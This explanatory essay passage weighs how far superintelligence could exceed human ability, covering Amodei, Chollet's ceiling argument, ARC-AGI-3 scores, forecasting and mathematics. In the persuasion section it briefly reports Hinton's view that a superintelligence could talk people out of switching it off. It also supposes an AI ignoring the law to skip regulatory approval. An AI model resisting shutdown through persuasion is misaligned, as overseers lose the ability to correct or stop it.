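Amodei also makes a claim about quality. In a passage about national security, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". Fortune (2026) reported this as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. That is a weaker claim, because ordinary Nobel winners would be no better than the best scientists alive, only more numerous. Amodei describes people who are all better than those scientists, though "much more capable" is as vague as Bostrom's "greatly exceeds".

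### Twice the gap between typical and top professionals

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines the margin by comparing it with a difference between people. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a superintelligence is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks:

ASI − best human = 2 × (best human − median professional)

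The project defines the "median professional" as the median of a hypothetical group: everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, if they had all been professionally trained for the job. Without this definition, the standard would vary with how many people work in a profession and how good they are.

The project measures the distances in standard deviations, much as IQ tests do. It takes the share of people the AI would outperform if new people could be drawn forever from the process that produced the existing ones, for example from parallel Earths, and finds where that share falls on a bell curve. If the best human is four standard deviations above the median, a level about one person in 31,600 reaches, the superintelligence has to be 12 above it, a level about one person in 6 × 10³² would reach.

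This use of "twice" makes sense, unlike Son's "10,000 times", because it compares two differences, which doesn't require a true zero. But the equal steps come from the bell curve, so they measure how rare an ability is among people, not how much more the machine could do with it. The method also fails for anything no human brain could do. If an AI can keep a whole library in mind at once, no sample of people, however large, will include its equal, so its distance above the median is infinite.

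The same formula defines a "superintelligent AI researcher", which is compared only with researchers at a leading AI company. Two other milestones have no margin. A "superhuman AI researcher" can replace all the human researchers, and a "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Those forecasts are about AI matching the best people, so even if they came true, they wouldn't show that the margin used to define the later superintelligence milestones is correct.

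AI Futures Project's earlier "superhuman coder" had to be as productive as a company with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labor. The current definitions separate quality from quantity. The project calls the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. It also limits the researcher AIs to 1 percent of the company's computing power, so nobody can reach the milestone just by running more of them.

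A margin can also sound larger than it is. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to beat groups of experts by a statistically significant margin in every family of tasks tested, and to keep improving itself. The margin is:

margin = average lead ÷ (standard deviation of the leads ÷ √number of tasks)

The suggested threshold for the margin is 2. Suppose an AI leads the experts by an average of one point, with a standard deviation of ten points. With 100 tasks the margin is 1, and the AI fails. With 400 tasks the margin is 2, and the AI passes. With 10,000 tasks the margin is 10, although the AI still leads by only one point. A significant margin is good evidence that a lead exists, but not that the lead is large.

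### Many copies of one mind

Some of these definitions don't require any single mind to be smarter than a person. An AI could be exactly as good as a human expert in each field but work ten times as fast. If 20,000 copies of it coordinated as well as the DeepMind team, they would finish the ten-year project in one year with an equally good result. If sharing memories also saved them the time that people spend in meetings, they would do better than the team and so count as a superintelligence for that kind of work.

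Genewein and colleagues accept this, writing that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies and that they set the standard high to avoid separating individuals from groups. They also write that running more copies of a system would not make an individual model more intelligent. In Bostrom's terms, the 20,000 copies would have speed and collective superintelligence, but not quality superintelligence. Even so, each copy would be an expert in every field, which no person is. The report treats a system at that level as a form of superintelligence, partway between its definitions of AGI and ASI.

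Copies of an ordinary person's mind are a harder case. If each has some small chance *p* of finding the key idea, the chance that at least one of *N* copies finds it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*p*) of finding the answer, at least one of 20,000 copies would find it 86 percent of the time. But the formula assumes the copies try different things, and identical minds with identical memories will tend to make the same mistakes. Somebody also has to recognize the right answer among 20,000 attempts, which is fairly easy for a mathematical proof and very hard for a plan to end a war. If the idea is beyond that kind of mind, as physics was beyond Vinge's dog, then *p* is zero and more copies won't help.

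| Definition | What the machine has to beat | Could copies of an expert-level mind meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues, minimum | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years, in a tenth of the time | Yes, if they are fast and work together well |
| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | Its own performance with people helping | Possibly, if they vastly outnumber the people |
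| Bostrom, strong superintelligence | All of humanity combined, by far | Possibly, with billions of copies or very fast ones |
| Amodei, country of geniuses | Any Nobel Prize winner, with each of millions of copies | No, because each copy has to be better |
| AI Futures Project | The best humans, by twice their lead over the median professional | Probably not, because the margin is one of quality |

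It would make no difference to a company competing with the 20,000 copies whether they won through numbers or insight. But the distinction matters a great deal for the comparisons with snails and chimpanzees, which are about thoughts that people can't have, whereas a human expert could follow any one copy's notes but would never catch up with the copies.

### What surveys have asked about size

Surveys of AI researchers have asked mostly about dates, but a few have also asked how far machines would surpass people. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the answers of 170 people surveyed in 2012 and 2013. Assuming that machines could already carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, respondents estimated the chance that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within a certain time. AI Impacts published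 its most recent results on a similar question, about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| | Müller and Bostrom | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 2012–2013 | October 2023 |
| Starting point | As good as a typical human at most professions | Better and cheaper than human workers at every task |
| Later machine | "Greatly surpasses" every human in most professions | "Vastly better" than humans at all professions |
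| Median chance within 2 years | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Median chance within 30 years | 75 percent | 60 percent |

The 75 percent partly reflects who answered. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, and their median was 90 percent. The other three groups had medians between 50 and 60 percent, with the most-cited AI researchers at 50. The AI Impacts figures come from 282 answers, because each of the 2,778 participants got only some of the questions.

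Müller and Bostrom's survey used "greatly", as Bostrom did in his book, without defining it. AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", which leaves "vastly" undefined and adds lower cost as another way to qualify. A machine that did a lawyer's work no better than a good lawyer, for a thousandth of the price, would count, so someone who answered 60 percent may have been thinking only of cost.

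In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the 10 percent makes no sense, because a machine built so differently from people couldn't beat them at everything and be only a little better. He thinks it would be vastly better from the first day. He is probably right about most tasks, since an AI with uneven abilities would reach the starting point only when it passed people at its weakest task, and by then it would be far ahead at the others. But the question was about all professions, and on its first day the machine might be only slightly better at whatever it had learned last. A careful respondent could therefore agree with him about most tasks and still answer 10 percent.

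AI Impacts also asked participants to make the same assumption about machines and estimate the chance that the rate of global technological improvement would increase dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten". The 298 who answered gave median estimates of 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty, both higher than the medians for "vastly better" machines. Perhaps they thought that machines only somewhat better than people could speed up technology tenfold if there were enough of them. But different people answered the two questions, and some may have taken "vastly better" to mean more than ten times better.

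## The view that human intelligence is already near a ceiling

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to forecasts of an AI with "10,000 IQ" because he thinks they treat intelligence like height, which has no obvious maximum. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell quotes a 2026 post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet wrote that increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and that more polishing barely changes a ball that is already nearly spherical.

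He argues that intelligence is the rate at which a mind turns experience into skill, that this rate has an optimum, and that people are already close to it. Machines will have more speed and memory, but he considers these separate from intelligence and says people can get most of the same benefits from tools such as notebooks and databases. If he is right, a superintelligence could be much faster than people but only slightly smarter.

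### Intelligence as a rate of learning

The definition comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because engineers can give a system as much skill as they like through training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may be unable to learn anything else.

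Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. The calculation takes into account what the system knew at the start and how different the tasks are from anything it has met before. Without the weights and averages, it is roughly:

intelligence = (skill × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two people who know no French, and are otherwise alike, pass the same exam after 300 and 600 hours of study. By Chollet's definition, the first is up to twice as intelligent as the second, at least at learning French. The definition therefore allows multiples of intelligence, and Chollet objects to a huge multiple because he thinks the rate of learning can't go high enough.

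Chollet didn't derive that limit in his paper. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, points out that Chollet proves no theorems about his definition, and calls the formal version unconvincing. The critique also mentions other kinds of efficiency, such as using less computing power, and Chollet's paper has a section on efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk. A mind could be close to the optimum in one kind of efficiency and far from it in another.

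Still, learning from experience probably has some limit. Suppose a hidden rule is equally likely to be any of a million possibilities, and each observation answers one yes-or-no question about it. No learner can reliably find the rule in fewer than about 20 observations, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A perfect learner would be only 1.25 times as efficient as people if they needed 25 observations, but 100 times as efficient if they needed 2,000. The limit is the same in both cases, so its existence doesn't show that people are near it.

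### An optimum for which problems?

The best possible learner also depends on the problems it has to solve. Yudkowsky gave an example in 2017 when he answered an earlier essay by Chollet, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails:

chance of heads next = (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

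If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, no rule predicts its flips better on average than Laplace's rule. But the rule can't recognize patterns. If the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeated four times, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads next at 5 in 14, or 36 percent, while a person sees the pattern and is almost sure of heads.

Yudkowsky thinks an ideal learner would surpass people in much the same way. His example is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method used by AIXI, an ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it would take unlimited computing power. The example shows that a learner could surpass people in theory, but not how far a real machine could surpass them.

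Chollet argued in the 2017 essay that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance across all possible problems. Towell uses the same theorem against him, concluding that human intelligence is near optimal only for the kinds of problems evolution tested. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, which also counters Towell's argument, is that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those from worlds with no patterns, while the real world is full of patterns. A method can therefore do well at nearly every problem that comes up here without doing well at every conceivable one.

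Towell can make this argument without the theorem, though. Evolution shaped the brain for problems such as keeping track of a few companions and planning a few steps of tool use. That doesn't guarantee that people are close to the best possible learners in other areas, such as how proteins fold.

### What the ARC tests show

Chollet's main evidence has been a series of puzzle tests called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described the original as a kind of IQ test for machines. It resists memorization and requires only basic knowledge a four- or five-year-old has, such as counting. Towell considers the evidence real because people scored about 85 percent, while AI systems scored much lower despite having far more data and computing power.

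That comparison is now out of date, and it only measured people against machines. People could have outperformed every machine of the time and still been far from the best possible performance.

In the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says people can solve every game, meaning that some people solved each one. About ten people tried each game, and usually at least half of them finished it.

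AI scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its earlier reasoning. The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date of results | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 percent | 99.9 percent |
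| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3 percent | 100 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2 percent | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8 percent | 97.5 percent |

These scores can't measure how far intelligence could exceed the human level. ARC Prize tests its games on people and keeps the difficulty within their reach, so people do well by design. If it used games that nobody could solve, the human score would fall to zero, but people would be no further from the optimum.

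The number of moves is more informative, because a player can always try to use fewer. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so that figure may not be final. The result suggests that a typical person isn't the best possible player of a new game, but it doesn't show how much better a player could be. A small improvement would be consistent with Chollet's comparison of human intelligence to a nearly round ball.

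Chollet could also reply that Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. His definition of intelligence takes prior knowledge and experience into account, so by that measure people may still be much more efficient learners. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, adds that success on ARC doesn't prove general intelligence, and he expects the model to have many problems with open-ended work.

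Researchers could better test Chollet's claim with tasks where they can calculate the minimum number of observations needed, as with the hidden rule, and compare it with the number people need. If people came close to the minimum on many different kinds of task, that would be good evidence that human intelligence is near a ceiling. Chollet would be wrong if a machine could learn such tasks from a tenth of the experience people need, starting with no more knowledge than they have.

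### Differences between people

If the average person learned at 90 percent of the optimal rate, nobody could learn more than 1.11 times as fast as average from the same experience. Yet people whose brains are similar in size and energy use differ enormously in achievement, for example in chess and mathematics. So either the average person learns at well below the optimal rate, or achievement depends mostly on something other than the rate of learning.

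Chollet took the second view in the 2017 essay, much of which Yudkowsky quotes. He wrote that a smart person raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape", and that people with very high IQs don't gain proportionally greater control over their lives or solve the major outstanding problems. He therefore concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. But he accepted that civilization as a whole might eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any one human.

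Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have failed for chimpanzees. The smartest chimps don't build rockets, but this never meant that people couldn't walk on the Moon. He also gave a genetic reason why geniuses are a poor guide to what is possible. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, and half the population has each one:

(1 ÷ 2)¹⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,024

Only about one person in a thousand would have the complete set of genes, too few for natural selection to favor each gene strongly. Nearly everyone therefore has the same complex mental machinery, and Einstein can't have had much of it that other people lacked. His brain also wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than normal. The best human minds result from small changes to one design, so they don't show how capable a different design could be.

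This reply is a strong argument against using human geniuses as an upper limit. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a weaker argument against the ball comparison. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and far surpassed the best humans after playing against itself for three days, which not even John von Neumann could have done alone. But the program played millions of games in those three days, so it learned in less time than a person but from much more experience, which Chollet's definition takes into account.

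The differences between people are also better evidence that average people fall short of the ceiling than that the best do. Perhaps a few people do learn at nearly the optimal rate, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. The brain evolved to run on about 20 watts and fit through the birth canal, and neither constraint has an obvious connection to the limits of learning.

### Memory, speed and tools

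Chollet regards memory and speed as separate from intelligence, and says machines' advantages in them are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Towell calls this the weakest point in the argument. A notebook can store 500 variables, but the person reading it can consider only about seven at once. A pattern that depends on all 500 together may not appear in any group of seven.

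A hypothetical panel has 500 switches and a lamp that lights whenever an even number of them are on. Someone who recorded the lamp and any seven of the switches through thousands of random settings would find no connection between them. A learner that could see all 500 at once could find the rule. People who know the rule can apply it with a pencil by counting the switches that are on, but taking notes may not be enough for them to discover such a rule.

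Towell's real example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The shape depends on interactions among many parts of the protein at once, and researchers worked on the problem for decades with supercomputers before AlphaFold solved it. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool people built. But if every AI counts as a human tool, no machine can be ahead of people with access to it, and the claim that the gap is small becomes true by definition.

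Towell accepts that people are close to optimal at learning from few examples, and thinks limited working memory is part of the reason. People can't hold everything in mind, so they have to compress it into simple ideas, which they can then use elsewhere. If so, a machine with more working memory, able to consider 500 variables at once, might be worse at finding simple explanations. But he objects that learning efficiency is only one of several abilities, and that people can be excellent at it and poor at others.

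The ARC results give Towell some support, because the two setups come close to comparing a notebook with a better memory. At the same "high" reasoning-effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 percent with notes alone and 99.9 percent when it kept its reasoning. If ARC measures intelligence, then memory contributes a great deal to it. Chollet holds that memory is separate from intelligence, in which case ARC scores measure both and are weaker evidence about either.

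Tools help less with speed. A calculator speeds up only the steps that a person hands over to it. If tools did half of a job instantly and the rest required human thought, the person would finish twice as fast. A mind running 1,000 times faster would speed up both halves. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but the computers for their experiments were no faster, they might make progress about 50 times faster.

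Chollet's 2017 essay credits civilization with most of what individual brains achieve. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum led by four masters. It was only one game, but it shows that a large group doesn't always match one more capable person.

A limit on intelligence in Chollet's sense would therefore still allow a large gap in results. Another reply to his essay, *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), argues that a simulated population of people of average intelligence would speed up science if it were large and fast enough.

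In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch makes a stronger claim about understanding. He calls people "universal explainers" who, with enough time and memory, can understand anything that any mind could explain. An ordinary computer is universal in a similar way, because with enough memory it can run any program that another computer can. If Deutsch is right, people could in principle understand any idea a superintelligence had. The main objection is that understanding some ideas might take people too long in practice. A billion-step proof, for example, would take one mathematician about 139 years to check.

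### A plateau below the ceiling

If AI progress stopped just above the level of the best humans, that would fit Chollet's view, but it could have other causes. Ord lists several limits that might stop AI from improving itself, and only one is a limit on intelligence as such.

| What progress runs into | Ord's description | What might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner needs experiments, can lose unbalanced games and can't predict some chaotic systems | Nothing |
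| Resources | The solar system has one star out of 200 billion in the galaxy | Expansion to other stars, which would be slow |
| Hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing | A different kind of computer |
| Methods | The best neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power | A different kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Data on many subjects is scarce, especially knowledge that people can't put into words | New experiments and experience |
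| The starting AI | Its own weaknesses may stop progress before any of the other limits | A different starting point |

Chollet's claim concerns the first row, but progress could stop at any of the others and still leave much room for a better system. Two processes of AI self-improvement could stop at different levels, depending on how they started, though Ord points out that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself.

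In July 2026, OpenAI found a small example of a false ceiling caused by the test setup. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, and no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same model solved all six levels of that game once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

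Even at a true ceiling, the last improvements may not be marginal. The roundness of a ball has a maximum, as the Legg-Hutter score does, but a bounded measure can hide large differences. Ord gives the example of reliability, which can't exceed 100 percent, while the average time between failures can grow without limit. Consider two systems that get each step of a job right 99 percent and 99.99 percent of the time. If a job has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it:

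0.99¹,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

0.9999¹,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The better system's success rate on each step is less than one percentage point higher, but it finishes the job nine times out of ten, while the other finishes about once in 23,000 attempts.

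## The view that greater intelligence would add little in practice

A mind could be far more intelligent than any person and still achieve only somewhat more, if most of what it tried to do depended on something other than intelligence. Chollet's ceiling is a separate claim about how intelligent a mind can be. Someone could reject that ceiling, expect machines to far surpass the best humans in intelligence, and still think the machines would need years to cure cancer because cells take time to grow.

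### Amodei's diminishing returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei set out the best-known version of this view in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He thinks people should likewise ask how much, and how soon, being smarter would help with a given task.

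He lists five things that intelligence can't replace. Experiments take time, and many have to follow one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts, and physics rules out others. Finally, some systems are chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. A better forecaster can then see only slightly further ahead:

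extra time = doubling time of errors × log₂(gain in precision)

If a forecast's errors double every two days, making the initial measurements a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by about 20 days, and making them a million times as precise extends it by about 40.

Amodei expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that smarter researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. He takes this as a sign that they lacked insight more than data.

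Amodei rejects the idea that greater intelligence would add little, calling it as implausible as an overnight transformation of the world, though he notes that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern. He does question the value of going far beyond genius. In an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he questioned whether a "Machine God" would be much more effective at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses. He granted that the ceiling is extremely high in chess and Go, but said that in the real world people have to try things and get medicines through the regulatory system.

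His figures for biology show that he is thinking mainly of delays. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be 100 to 200 times the normal pace, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, which would be only 100 times. This is because several rounds of experiments, each building on the last, can fit in a decade but perhaps not in a year. On this view, the speedup from a superintelligence depends on how long it has to work, so no single multiple describes it.

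Dario Amodei does not expect AI itself to stop improving. In September 2026, he told CBS News that the technology was developing at an exponential rate (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). In the essay, he predicts that AI will probably help to build smarter AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other things will limit its effects.

### Does Amodei believe in superintelligence?

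In April 2026, a post on the internet forum LessWrong argued that Amodei probably doesn't believe in superintelligence, in the sense that he doesn't expect intelligence beyond the human level to greatly increase the power to shape the world. Several readers objected to the wording because Amodei's "country of geniuses" would consist of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, which satisfies Bostrom's definition. He could therefore believe in superintelligence but expect less from it than the post's author did.

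One reader split the disagreement into three questions: how intelligent machines can become, how hard the world is to change, and how far people or machines would choose to hold back. The reader guessed that Amodei and his critic disagreed mostly on the second question.

Critics' best argument against this view is that a better mind would need fewer experiments. If a treatment takes 20 experiments in a row, at three months each, the experiments take five years no matter how fast anyone thinks between them. A researcher who learned enough from each result to need only five experiments would finish in 15 months. Amodei expects AI to design better experiments and to learn more from the first round, but he thinks some minimum number would still be needed.

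One reader argued that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle experiments beyond those that established the laws only save computation. Others replied that the laws describe how things change but not what exists, so even with unlimited computing power, a mind would need to know what a dog is before it could say anything useful about dogs. But researchers have already collected an enormous amount of data about dogs and people, and nobody in the discussion could say how much more a superintelligence might extract from it.

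Another argument was that the point of diminishing returns to intelligence must be far away, because people with similar brains achieve such different things. Amodei's own evidence partly supports this. He observes that a tiny number of biologists make most of the big discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. This suggests that returns to intelligence are high up to the level of those biologists, but it doesn't show whether returns stay high beyond that level.

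Amodei may also be describing a pace he would choose. He writes in a footnote that a "tame" future is good for society, and that his forecast is probably close to the limit of what people can absorb without extreme turbulence. He told Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about people might go to Mars and build a society of automated factories, but that this isn't the problem he is trying to solve. If his forecast of a decade of medical progress partly reflects restraint, it is weaker evidence of what a superintelligence could do. An AI that ignored the law, for example, wouldn't have to wait for regulatory approval, although it would still have to wait for cells to grow.

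### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further than Amodei in April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. They thought AI could "blow past human performance" in relatively few real-world tasks, as it has in chess, where people are limited by their speed. In many other areas, they expected chance to cause a high "irreducible error" and thought people were already close to that limit.

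Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who quotes the passage in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, generally disagrees with them but writes that he has never found a decisive refutation of this prediction.

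*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample. Human methods for predicting protein shapes stalled at about 40 percent accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. The reply attributes the stall to the limits of human understanding, rather than to slow thinking or the problem itself. It concludes that nobody can judge from a position of lesser understanding how much of the world is due to chance.

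This is a good reason not to assume that human performance is the limit of what is possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor said that such tasks were few, and protein structure could be one of them, so their own two examples are a fairer test of their claim.

The reply also uses the history of chess against their emphasis on people working with machines. From 1998 until at least 2017, Garry Kasparov argued that a person and a computer playing together would beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, the person had nothing left to contribute by about 2013. University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports a similar result. The AI picked the winner in nearly four out of five cases, and adding human judgments made it less accurate. The tournament covered new companies rather than elections, but the result weakens the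 idea that a team with AI tools will always do at least as well as the AI alone.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were arguing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI's effects would depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how capable it becomes. They called AI transformative, expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the possibility that it would automate AI research. Their position is compatible with a very large gap between AI and human intelligence.

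They cite Amodei's forecast of a compressed century as an example of the opposite view, which they say often ignores such bottlenecks. This is a little unfair to Amodei's essay, which lists them at length. The forum post had criticized the same essay for predicting too little from superintelligence.

### Forecasting

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, professional forecasters led the best bots by about 20 points a question in Metaculus's comparisons. That lead had almost vanished by spring 2026. In December 2026, Ben Wilson reported for Metaculus that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August.

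The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest with about 50 questions a season, open to people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning in the summer, but AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won. Luck strongly affects who wins with so few questions, so the change from third place to first is weaker evidence than the comparison between teams.

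Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right, because they would expect a tie if people were already near the limit. The lead was also about as small in spring as in summer, which might be the start of a plateau. But two seasons are too few to tell, and bots that were still improving would also tie with people at some point.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander estimates about a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best humans. Daniel Reeves makes the case for a plateau. He coauthored a 2010 study of sports results and box office receipts, which found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, were only 3 to 6 percent more accurate than simple statistical models. Nearly all of the remaining error may have been chance.

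Alexander replies that sports are unusually hard to predict by design. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch a contest with a known winner. He compares forecasts in sports and geopolitics using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a set of forecasts. The sports markets did 0.04 better than guessing 50 percent every time, while professionals on Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, do 0.13 better. A limit found in sports is therefore weak evidence of a similar limit in elections.

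He then tries to estimate where the limit might be on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, the best bots in mid-2026 scored about 30, professionals score about 35, and a perfect forecaster would score about 100. In each of his three estimates, he assumes that AI's eventual lead over the best humans will be as large as some earlier advance. He bases one estimate on Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a better record than most professionals. He bases another on chess, where the best programs can now give a top player a head start of 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three.

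The last column below shows how long bots would take to go from a score of 30 to each limit if they gained 0.9 points a month, the pace Alexander gives for recent progress.

| AI beats the best humans by as much as | Highest score | Probability given to an event that happens, when the market says 50 percent | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets beat simple models | 56 | 54 percent | 2.4 years |
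| Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals | 65 | 56 percent | 3.2 years |
| Three pawns in chess | 85 | 62 percent | 5.1 years |

These are guesses by analogy, and Alexander says the true figure could be completely different. If he is roughly right, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that people are near the limit, but the best possible forecaster would still be uncertain about most of what people are uncertain about now. It would give a probability of 54 or 62 percent where the market gives 50.

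Is that a small gain? It depends on how often someone can use it. Suppose a forecaster can keep finding even-odds bets that it wins 54 percent of the time, and stakes 8 percent of its money on each. After 1,000 bets it would typically have about 25 times what it started with:

1.08⁵⁴⁰ × 0.92⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 25

One startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He said it could not multiply the money by as much again, because it had already taken the easy profits and others had started competing for the rest. This is an example of diminishing returns in Amodei's sense, since the AI was as good at forecasting as before but had run out of people to win money from.

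Lower cost also matters, even when AI forecasts are no more accurate than human ones. Alexander asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that the US rate of colds and other respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Its estimate was 7 percent, based on 212 sources, and it took five minutes and cost him $8. A second AI's estimate was 8.8 percent, and a human expert's was 5 to 10 percent. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right, but a team of human experts would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. A government could therefore consult AI on thousands of decisions that it now makes without a forecast.

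### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to score than forecasting because people often change their minds for good reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. A fair test would have AI compete with experienced salespeople or negotiators to persuade listeners who would lose real money by giving in. A study in which people move a few points on a political questionnaire would not settle whether the prediction is right.

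The possible advantage also depends on how well people already do. If a skilled persuader succeeds with 60 listeners out of 100, a machine can do at most about 1.7 times as well. If the persuader succeeds with only one in 100, as might happen when asking for their savings, a machine could in principle do 100 times as well. The prediction of a small advantage is therefore boldest for the most harmful requests, where human persuaders usually fail. It implies that almost everyone who refuses a skilled human would refuse any persuader. That would be surprising, since people who see through one fraud sometimes fall for another.

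Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Hinton expects that a superintelligence could talk any person out of switching it off. Neither view can be tested now, because no superintelligence exists.

As with forecasting, a machine that was only as persuasive as a human could still achieve far larger results. If it persuaded one listener in 100, the same rate as a human, but held a million conversations at once, it would win over 10,000 people.

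### Mathematics

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence that greater ability can matter a great deal. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted how many famous open problems had been solved. Of the 100 that papers mention most often, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were resolved in any one year.

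At most 31 solutions in those 34 years is 0.91 a year, and 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year:

64 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 70

At the old rate, the same 32 solutions would have taken about 35 years. This speedup is much larger than Amodei's tenfold for biology, but it fits his argument because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments.

The count measures speed most directly. It is less clear how far it also measures depth, meaning the ability to have ideas that people would not have had. AI systems can work on hundreds of problems at once, while a human mathematician may spend years on one and risk getting no result. If a good specialist with three free years could have solved each of the 32 problems, the results would mostly show the value of having more workers.

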